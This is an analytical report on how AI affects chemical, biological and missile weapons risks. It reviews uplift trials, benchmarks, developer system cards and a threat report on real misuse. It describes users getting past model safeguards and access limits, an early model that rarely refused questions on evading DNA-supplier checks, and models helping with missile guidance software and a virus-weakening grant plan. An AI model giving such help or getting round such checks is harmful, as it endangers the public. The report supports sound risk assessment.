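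Automated laboratories could make some existing warning signs less useful. Inspectors and customs officers look for unusual purchases of chemicals and equipment, but a customer of a cloud laboratory may not buy either. The group concludes that monitoring purchases may therefore give incomplete information. However, the provider holds the materials, runs the machines and can record every request, so its files can provide evidence instead. The group cites a 2025 RAND paper that identified only 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. A regulator could contact all of them much more easily than all the world's chemical suppliers.

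The group therefore recommends that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software, starting with those that give access to anyone. It also says the OPCW should work with experts from member states to develop indicators of misuse, such as unusual patterns of requests, and should use the same kinds of AI tools to search for dangerous chemicals similar to known agents and for gaps in the treaty's lists. The treaty bans chemical weapons even if they are unlisted, but inspectors are more likely to find something they have been told to look for.

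The advice is limited partly because the experts relied on presentations and published research, most of it about legitimate chemistry, and didn't test whether AI helps anyone make a weapon. Much of their language is therefore about what "may" or "could" happen. The OPCW also has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it can only try to persuade software companies. Persuasion won't help with open-source tools that people run on their own computers, where no company sees the requests. When they presented the results in April, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) emphasised in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* that the group confined itself to science and left the politics to the Director-General and the member states.

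The OPCW group sounds more worried than Bajema and Zarka's chemists that skill will matter less. It writes of "reduced dependence on tacit human expertise", while the chemists insisted that practical experience remains a barrier. They differ partly because the group was examining where well-equipped laboratories are heading, while the chemists were thinking about somebody trying to make a weapon in secret. That person can't easily use such a laboratory, at least while providers check their customers and orders.

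### Whether biology should come first

Most public work on AI and these weapons is about biology. Officials have limited money and attention, so it matters whether this focus reflects the danger or just researchers' interests.

Biological weapons are a particular concern because a contagious disease can spread from a small release to the whole world, while a chemical attack harms only the people it reaches. In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in which senior leaders faced a fictional pandemic caused by extremists who had used AI to engineer a virus. In the scenario, the pandemic led to more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. NTI concluded that such misuse is "a plausible near-term risk". A comment article in *Nature*, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), urged governments to decide more quickly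 which risks deserve most attention, and to draw on their long experience with pandemic-scale dangers in biological research.

Other facts support giving biology priority. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, a small amount of a pathogen can be grown into more, and many of the design tools are free. Governments that wait for proof of the threat may not get it until there is an outbreak, and defences such as vaccines take time to prepare. These defences also help against natural diseases, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

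NTI's scenario cannot show how likely these events are, though, because the organisers chose the number of deaths. The chance of success matters as much as the harm, and the difficulties of producing and weaponising biological agents all lower that chance.

Bajema and Zarka complain that attention to biology crowds out nuclear and chemical risks, though they don't deny that biological risks are serious. Most of the experts they interviewed thought AI did not fundamentally change the decision to seek biological weapons, even if it lowered some barriers. Bajema and Zarka want governments to examine all the combinations of AI and WMD before deciding where to concentrate.

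Of the three weapon types, attackers have used chemical weapons most often in recent years. The Syrian government used sarin and chlorine in its civil war, Islamic State used sulfur mustard, and assassins used nerve agents against Sergei Skripal in 2018 and Alexei Navalny in 2020. Yet Blum, writing in a collection published in January 2025, knew of no public study designed to assess what AI adds to the chemical threat. OpenAI said in 2024 that it focused on biological threats because they had the lowest barriers to entry of the catastrophic risks. Blum calls this "highly debateable and probably wrong".

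OpenAI and Blum may mean different things by "catastrophic". If it means millions of deaths, few chemical attacks would qualify, and biology could have the lowest barriers among the remaining threats. If it means any WMD attack, Blum has the stronger argument, because people have repeatedly carried out chemical attacks but hardly ever a large biological one.

Whether chemical or biological weapons pose the greater risk depends heavily on how likely a man-made pandemic is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that chemical attacks kill 100 people in an average year and a man-made pandemic would kill 10 million. If the pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, it accounts for 1,000 expected deaths a year, ten times as many as chemical attacks. If the chance is 1 in a million, it accounts for 10. Both chances are so small that we can't tell from history which is right, and serious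 people believe each. To compare what AI adds, an assessor would also need to know how much it raises each risk, which could change the ranking again.

The priority given to biological risks could also reinforce itself, because funders pay for biological studies, the studies find biological risks, and officials then read a literature that is mostly about biology. Lentzos, who works on biological weapons, describes a period of "hyperbole" in 2023, when a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that chatbots could guide students with no scientific background towards a pandemic virus. Few of the reports and political statements that followed discussed the uncertainties at length. In early 2025 she judged that the risk from chatbots was still hypothetical. Models have improved a great deal since then, so her judgment can't be used to assess today's systems, but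 her account of how the attention grew still holds.

Biology probably deserves the largest share of spending on worst cases, because only a contagious agent could cause harm on that scale without a large arsenal. Chemistry still deserves attention, because testing what a model can do for a chemist costs little compared with preparing for a pandemic, and customer checks at automated laboratories can cover both fields. AI companies have made some progress on including chemistry. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, now covers chemical as well as biological threats. There is still much less public evidence on chemistry, but officials should not take a lack of studies on a chemical risk as a sign that the risk is low.

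## Reading benchmarks and controlled trials

If a chatbot helps novices towards a biological weapon, novices with a chatbot should do better at the relevant work than novices with only a search engine. Researchers have now compared the two groups, and AI made a large difference on computer-based tasks but no clear difference in the laboratory.

Three kinds of test come up in this debate. A question benchmark tests a model by itself on a fixed set of questions with known answers. In a computer-based uplift study, people attempt tasks on screen with or without AI, so the result also depends on how well they use the AI. A laboratory trial makes the same comparison for physical work. It comes closest to what an attacker would have to do, but it takes much longer.

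### Question benchmarks

The most quoted benchmark result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. METR reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in the experts' own specialties. People are supposed to learn troubleshooting only through practice, so the result worried many specialists.

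The 94% is the model's rank against experts, though, not the share of questions it answered correctly. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Experts average about 22% on this test, so a model can beat nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague, as a virologist with a failed experiment normally would.

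A benchmark also removes much of the difficulty a novice would face. Specialists write the questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice whose cell cultures keep dying may not know which details matter, and may not recognise a bad answer.

Benchmarks used to be most useful for showing that a model was safe to release. If a model scored lower than a specialist, it probably couldn't replace one, and the developer could release it with some confidence. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model scored higher than any human expert on all four of its knowledge benchmarks. The benchmarks can therefore no longer show that the model is safe, although a high score doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

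Test designers have responded with harder and messier material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data, because older benchmarks relied on clean charts and images chosen for scientific papers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another OpenAI test, in which a model must predict the outcome of experiments that seven academics had run but not yet published. The model can't have memorised those results, but there are only 21 of them.

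### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory test so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

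The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The tasks simulated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, announced in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

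| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P value for the main result was 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a result at least this good about three times in four. So the trial gives no evidence that AI helped people complete the whole sequence. But only nine of the 153 people succeeded, which is too few to rule out an effect.

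A confidence interval shows how much room that leaves. The usual approximation starts from the difference between the two rates and its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by luck from one trial to the next:

Difference = 4/77 − 5/76 = 0.052 − 0.066 = −0.014

Standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

95% interval = −0.014 ± 1.96 × 0.038 ≈ −0.09 to +0.06

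The true effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6. A gain of 6 points would nearly double the success rate, from 6.6% to almost 13%, so the trial doesn't prove that AI is no help to novices.

This approximation is rough when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues use a better method to estimate the ratio between the two rates and get 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On that calculation, AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

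The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected a larger effect. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. However, the interval excludes the gain of more than 20 points that the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

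### Signs of a smaller effect

People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where they also succeeded about six days sooner. The P value for that task was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and the P value fell to 0.025. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would have a P value of 0.059 or lower.

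Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they announced beforehand. Still, a probable modest benefit seems a fairer reading of the whole trial than no benefit.

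The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a participant who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few persistent people can therefore put their group ahead at every step.

Success was concentrated in a small number of people. In the internet group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, only about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% completed the whole sequence. An assessor worried about a determined attacker should probably care more about such people than about the average novice. Only four people in one group and five in the other completed the sequence, too few to show how much AI helps people like them.

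### The computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, done entirely on computers, with eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could consult several leading models.

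Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, so they were right about three and a half times as often. The abstract has "4.16× more accurate", and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy they are about 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The effect is still large, and the interval around the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

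On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

The models often did better without human help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while the novices who could consult such models averaged 25%. Many participants checked the models' answers or hesitated between them, and they must sometimes have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A study of people using AI can therefore underestimate what the AI itself can do.

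The novices were also very overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. A confident mistake on a test only lowers the score, but in a laboratory it can waste weeks of work, and with a dangerous agent it could injure the person who made it.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. They measured this by whether a participant gave any sign of difficulty, so some may have struggled without mentioning it. Even so, the models' refusals didn't stop most participants from doing well.

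### How both results can be true

The two studies differed much more in their tasks than in their models. Participants used largely the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the gap in results. A novice can succeed on a written test by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the instructions and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a technique looks like.

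The different starting points also limit the comparison. Because 55% of the internet group could already grow cells, AI could have multiplied that rate by at most about 1.8. People without AI answered only 5% of the written questions correctly, which left far more room for improvement.

One exception in Zhang and colleagues' results supports this explanation. On a long virology task, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given the participants the key scientific paper for that task, so nobody had to find it. This suggests that AI helped on the other tasks partly by finding and explaining information, which would matter less to an actor who already had good sources. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and some models refused to help.

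*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that errors by the AI models, as well as poor laboratory skills, held back novices in the Active Site trial. The paper examines conversations and notebooks from the DNA task, the only one where the AI group did worse. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. This is a purely computational problem, and the models often got it wrong.

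In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI had requested the right pieces, and only 12 went on to succeed. This made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle, because about four in five failed there. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate is 41%.

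The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general, but it is useful as an upper limit for estimating what better advice might do. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task. That is twice the actual rate and well above the internet group's 18%.

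Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and give better answers to badly written questions. This is the best reason to expect a larger effect if somebody repeats the trial today. But nobody has shown that novices using the newer models finish more often, and good advice on one decision may only get them as far as the next obstacle.

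### Objections to the trial

Some critics say that the trial studied the wrong people. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and a real attacker might have more training or patience. Chan and colleagues suggest that the people most likely to succeed with AI may be those who already know enough biology to ask good questions and spot bad answers. In METR's account, one of the trial's researchers acknowledges that the trial directly tested only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work. But many public warnings have been about such novices, and before the trial specialists disagreed widely about what novices could do even without AI. The internet group's 6.6% now gives them a baseline.

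The participants may also have used AI badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture, although the models could examine photographs of an experiment. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so asking more questions doesn't seem to help. Using AI more skillfully might help, and people may become more skillful as they get used to these tools.

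The tasks also differed from a real weapons effort in ways that bias the result in both directions. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, used a virus that is easier to make than a dangerous one, and switched off the extra filters that companies use to block hazardous biology questions. All of this made success easier than it would be for somebody working in secret. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get help from other people. The trial also left out finding suppliers and setting up a laboratory, where an assistant good at research and planning might be more useful. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

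The most damaging objection to the trial is the age of the models it tested. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and the paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. As of December 2026, the tested models are well over a year old. The results are still useful as evidence about those models and as a baseline for later trials, but they don't show that today's models are safe.

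A trial of this length can't fit into a commercial release schedule. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that SecureBio received access to OpenAI's latest model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. METR proposes running laboratory trials separately, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check whether the quicker tests predict anything real. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate of the cost of one leading biology benchmark, and adding another model to a trial costs relatively little. METR thinks the main constraint is a shortage of people who can run such a study.

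That plan works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. The company can do this for models that people use through its website or app. Once users have downloaded an open-weight model, a trial that finds a problem six months later comes too late for the company to change their copies.

### What researchers have not tested

By the middle of 2026, researchers and companies had published at least 11 trials that compared people with and without AI on biological tasks. Only two took place in a laboratory, the Active Site trial and a pilot with ten people, and both used novices. The rest tested written plans, predictions or answers on a computer, so the literature measures knowledge much better than practical ability.

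Some of the computer-based trials included experts. In one Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, though the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. No laboratory trial included experts, or even people with some biological training. This is a serious gap because many specialists expect people who already have skills to benefit most. It is also hard to fill, because skilled participants are difficult to recruit, success in original research is hard to define in advance, and a realistic experiment on the most dangerous work would itself be a risk.

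Those trials also leave out chemical and nuclear weapons. Active Site has suggested extending its method to making chemicals, which ought to be practical with harmless substances. A public nuclear trial is harder to imagine because researchers can't give participants uranium. The closest equivalents are the government's classified tests of models' nuclear knowledge. An assessor can't apply the biological results to either field because the skills and barriers differ.

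### What developers say about their latest models

Companies use these tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. They publish the decision in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes how the company tested it.

In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which crosses the company's first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1. Anthropic also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has not crossed the second threshold, CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

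The CB-1 judgement doesn't contradict the Active Site trial. The model is more than a year newer than most of those in the trial, and a person with a basic technical background may know more than the trial's novices. But the judgement comes from the developer's own assessment, not from a published trial in which people did better in a laboratory with the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so a statement that an older model fell below the threshold may not mean quite the same as one about a recent model. In November the company released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An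 assessor therefore has to record which of the two an actor could get, as well as what the underlying model can do.

OpenAI has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" one above it, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological tests for each. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, as High for biological and chemical abilities. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

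Two of the newer tests in OpenAI's card show how much judgement goes into such ratings. In the first, GPT-6.2 Astra tried to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. Turner quotes OpenAI's admission that it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result, so the score is hard to interpret. In the second, two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for ideas for new biological threats. They judged that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or new scenarios. That is reassuring, but it is the opinion of two people who deliberately used simple prompts, and OpenAI has kept the details secret for safety reasons.

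Outside testers can catch things that a developer misses. SecureBio found no distinct jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities over earlier models, but it found that an early version, with the separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading DNA suppliers' checks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on that test. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. The problem was in one layer of the safeguards, so it is not a reason to raise the estimate of what the model knows.

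### What "could not rule out" means

Companies sometimes apply a threshold without claiming that a model has crossed it. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks while saying it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could give that level of help. More recently OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical abilities in hacking.

When a company says it can't rule out that a model is dangerous, it means only that the tests did not show the model to be safe enough to go without extra safeguards. Suppose a company will clear a model only if it scores below the experts on a benchmark. A model that scores above them fails that condition, even though nobody has seen it help a novice do anything. The company then can't rule out the danger, and a sensible company will add safeguards.

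Whether a developer can rule out danger depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. A developer with poor tests will be unable to rule out much, while one with better tests might clear the same model or show that it is dangerous. A change from "ruled out" to "could not rule out" therefore doesn't necessarily measure how much more dangerous models have become. The change may come partly from models getting better and partly from old benchmarks becoming too easy to show that a model is safe.

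Company incentives make the phrase harder to interpret. A warning can make a product sound powerful and its maker responsible, but it also commits the company to safeguards that cost money and annoy legitimate scientists. Those drawbacks make the warning somewhat more credible, but it still isn't a measurement of uplift. An official who needs a measurement should ask which test the model failed to clear, what result would have cleared it, and whether anyone has tried the task with real people.

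Anthropic's CB-1 judgement is stronger than "could not rule out", because the company concludes that the model has the ability. An assessor should record it as a positive judgement from an interested party with access to unpublished tests. The assessor should record "could not rule out" as an unanswered question, with the date and the model's name.

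## Reading records of real misuse

Benchmarks and trials measure what models and people can do in a test, but not whether people working on a weapon use AI, or what they use it for. Records of real use can show this. AI companies hold most of these records because they can see what customers ask their models to do.

The main public example is a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, ranging from fake dating apps to missile design. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and warns that they aren't typical, so an assessor can't use them to estimate how common misuse is. The weapons and biology cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved Fable or Mythos, perhaps because stronger safeguards kept such users out or because the company hasn't caught them.

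For each case, an assessor should try to establish what the user attempted, what the model added, what happened afterwards and what the company could not see. Because the company has the conversations, it usually knows much more about the attempt than about the result, which occurs in a workshop, a laboratory or a customs office.

### A missile programme in Yemen

The cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which is very fast and can manoeuvre on its way to the target. Anthropic doesn't name the group, but Volz (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) and McPhillips (*Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*) think the details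 point to the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia.

Claude wrote and adjusted guidance software, which steers a missile and keeps it stable, and ran a flight simulation. The users ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests.

The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours, the users asked Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

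The failed launch is weak evidence of whether Claude's software was any good, because Anthropic doesn't give the cause of the failure. A sceptic can point out that the launch failed despite all this help, while somebody more worried can reply that rockets often fail during development and that the cell had an engineering adviser on hand the same day. There is also no baseline for judging how much Claude helped, since the cell already had hardware and expertise, and nobody knows how long its members would have taken to write the same code themselves.

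Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation software that works offline without Claude. After the ban, the company could no longer observe the programme, which may have continued.

### Missiles and the delivery stage

Anthropic classifies this case under conventional weapons, which fits the evidence, since nothing it has published suggests that the cell wanted a nuclear, biological or chemical warhead. But missiles can also deliver WMD, which is why supplier states control missile technology. Bajema and Zarka include missile guidance among the ways AI could help with nuclear delivery. An assessor who read only the biology chapter of the threat report would therefore miss the report's best evidence on delivery, the last stage of the development pathway.

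How much the help matters depends on the warhead. A conventional warhead has to land close to its target, so good guidance is valuable. A nuclear warhead can miss by several hundred metres and still destroy much of a city, so a state building a nuclear missile might care more about range and payload. A better missile also doesn't help a WMD effort that has no weapon for it to carry. The Yemen case is evidence that a group with hardware can use AI to write delivery software. To count it towards a particular nuclear or chemical threat, an assessor would need separate evidence of a warhead.

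Anthropic describes three other cases of weapons development. Users in China worked on an anti-torpedo system and on software for planning attacks on air defences, and a group in Russia worked on a swarm of attack drones. In all three cases, the users already had expertise in the weapons and mainly needed software, which fits the view that AI speeds up capable actors. Users' claims about themselves are weak evidence. For example, the drone developers said they had money from Russia's Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic couldn't verify it.

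### Testing the models on weapons software

Anthropic has also directly tested how well Claude writes guidance software, which the Yemen case doesn't show. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a test in which models had to write flight software for a small simulated drone. Each model had a fixed number of flights and could study the results to improve its code.

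| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% |
| Drop a payload within 5 metres of a slow-moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% |
| Do the same with a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none |

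Hardly any model could hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or was surrounded by decoys. When the simulation cut off the drone's satellite navigation, Opus 5 still got about a third of its flights to within five metres of the destination. All the models did badly when the navigation signal was subtly false.

Small differences between the models in the first two rows mean little. Each percentage comes from 60 launches, but each model wrote the software only five times and each version was launched 12 times, so one good or bad program affects 12 results. The gap between the Claude models in the table and Kimi K3 on the first task is much harder to attribute to chance.

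Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum, since a real user could search the internet, test real hardware and correct the model's mistakes. That is fair, but visibility is also worse in the real world than in a simulation, and equipment can fail in more ways. The company never compared people with and without the models, so it did not measure uplift. The baseline without the models may also be high, since people have already developed software that automatically flies Ukrainian drones the last few hundred metres to a target. Anthropic also expects materials and manufacturing to remain important constraints.

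These results are only indirect evidence about WMD delivery, because a small drone and a ballistic missile need different software and none of the tests involved a nuclear, biological or chemical payload. The results do make it more believable that the Yemen cell got useful engineering work from Claude.

### Paperwork for a Russian buyer

In another case, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to help buy dual-use goods, including magnetic sensors, oxygen systems for aircrews and several thousand wafers for the kind of solar cells used in space. The user was also arranging to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

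Claude looked for suppliers and drafted enquiries, tender documents and letters about shipping. Together with other software, it collected prices for about 40 items per tender and updated the buyer's spreadsheets, work that would have taken a clerk a lot of time. The enquiries concealed who would use the goods, but the buyer's briefings to their director openly described the aim as getting round European trade controls.

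All of this made the buyer's office work faster but gave the buyer no secret knowledge. Faster office work could still help a weapons programme at the acquisition stage, because a small purchasing office could approach more suppliers and needs only one of them to be careless. The goods still have to get past the supplier's checks and a customs officer, which AI does not remove.

The buyer described one order as already shipped, but Anthropic doesn't report whether anything arrived. The user named Russian government or defence customers for some orders, and Anthropic couldn't confirm who the customer was for others. Anthropic doesn't connect any of the goods with WMD. An assessor can use the case as an example of how AI might help a covert buyer, but not as evidence that a WMD programme has used it this way.

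It also shows why this activity is hard to spot. A hospital, a university and a missile factory may all request a quotation for the same sensor in the same words. Anthropic makes this point about the Russian case, where each request looked mundane. The briefings revealed the purpose, but a more careful buyer would not have used an American company's chatbot to write them.

### Five biology cases

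Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. In all five, the scientists had bypassed the company's limits on who may use its models. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

| Research | What Claude did | Why Anthropic was concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread | Blocked the first requests, for help with a grant application; later helped edit research documents | The work could make the virus more harmful, and a military institute was to carry it out |
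| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weaker models helped with planning, data analysis and writing | A strain that spread between people could cause a pandemic |
| How poxviruses disable immune defences | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | The same knowledge could help to weaken a virus or strengthen it |
| New molecules based on animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and a design program | The aim was new medicines, but some of the molecules could paralyse |
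| Redesigned toxins | Helped with design and with quarterly progress reports | The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of some agents vague |

In the bird flu case, the scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models had blocked this kind of work, so all the exchanges were with its weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that the scientist gained little beyond clerical help. That estimate is plausible, but it also suits the company because it implies that the safeguards worked.

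The poxvirus application is better evidence of what a recent model can add. Opus 5 supplied the main hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan, which is much more than clerical help. But the application only proposed experiments, and the applicants said they had a high-containment laboratory. Claude saved skilled people time, though nobody measured how much. Its safeguards did not block the request, because the plan was explicitly about weakening a virus.

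The safeguards also did not stop most of the venom and toxin work. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it was not meant to block trained scientists' research on new medicines. An assessor who counts every unblocked request as a failure would therefore overstate how often the safeguards failed at their intended job.

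None of the five cases involves a novice, although many specialists worry most about novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Respondents saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less skilled actors and states. The absence of novices from Anthropic's record is only weak evidence against that view, because the company selected the cases for novelty, its classifier stops many novices at the first question, and it can't see anyone who uses an open-weight model at home.

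Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips describes all of them as research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", but if most were ordinary, fewer than half fit that description. Readers also can't convert the count into a rate, because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts or users it searched.

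### Why the content does not reveal the intent

Anthropic writes of the scientists in its five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." There is a scientific reason for this caution as well as a legal one. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals can help health officials recognise a dangerous natural strain, or help somebody make a dangerous one. Both may involve the same questions, data and experiments, and differ in what somebody later does with the results.

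Even a scientist working on a weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that employed thousands of researchers and whose ultimate purpose was to make biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of them had described the work honestly to a chatbot, it would have sounded peaceful. People who say they want to cause harm are probably not very sophisticated, so a company that searches for such statements will mostly catch amateurs.

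That leaves clues from outside the conversation, such as who employs the user and whether they hide their identity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 of every 100 dual-use projects in countries where Anthropic offers no service belong to weapons programmes. Every scientist there has to get round the access limits to use Claude, so evading them doesn't distinguish the 2 weapons projects from the other 98. A link to a military institute is more informative. If half of the weapons projects and 5% of the innocent ones have such a link, that makes 1 weapons project and about 5 innocent ones. A project with a military link then has about a 17% chance of belonging to a weapons programme, up from 2%. That may be enough to justify closing an account, but about five in six of the projects affected would be innocent.

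The request to keep descriptions of toxins vague is similarly hard to interpret, because a weapons programme would keep such details secret, but so might a laboratory with a patent to protect.

People who have seen the same cases interpret them very differently. Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying of the chikungunya work, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the threat report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber believes that Russia, China and North Korea all have illegal biological weapons programmes, and he may be right, but the published cases alone don't establish his conclusion. It also relies on his view of those governments, which an official who quotes him should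 record as separate evidence.

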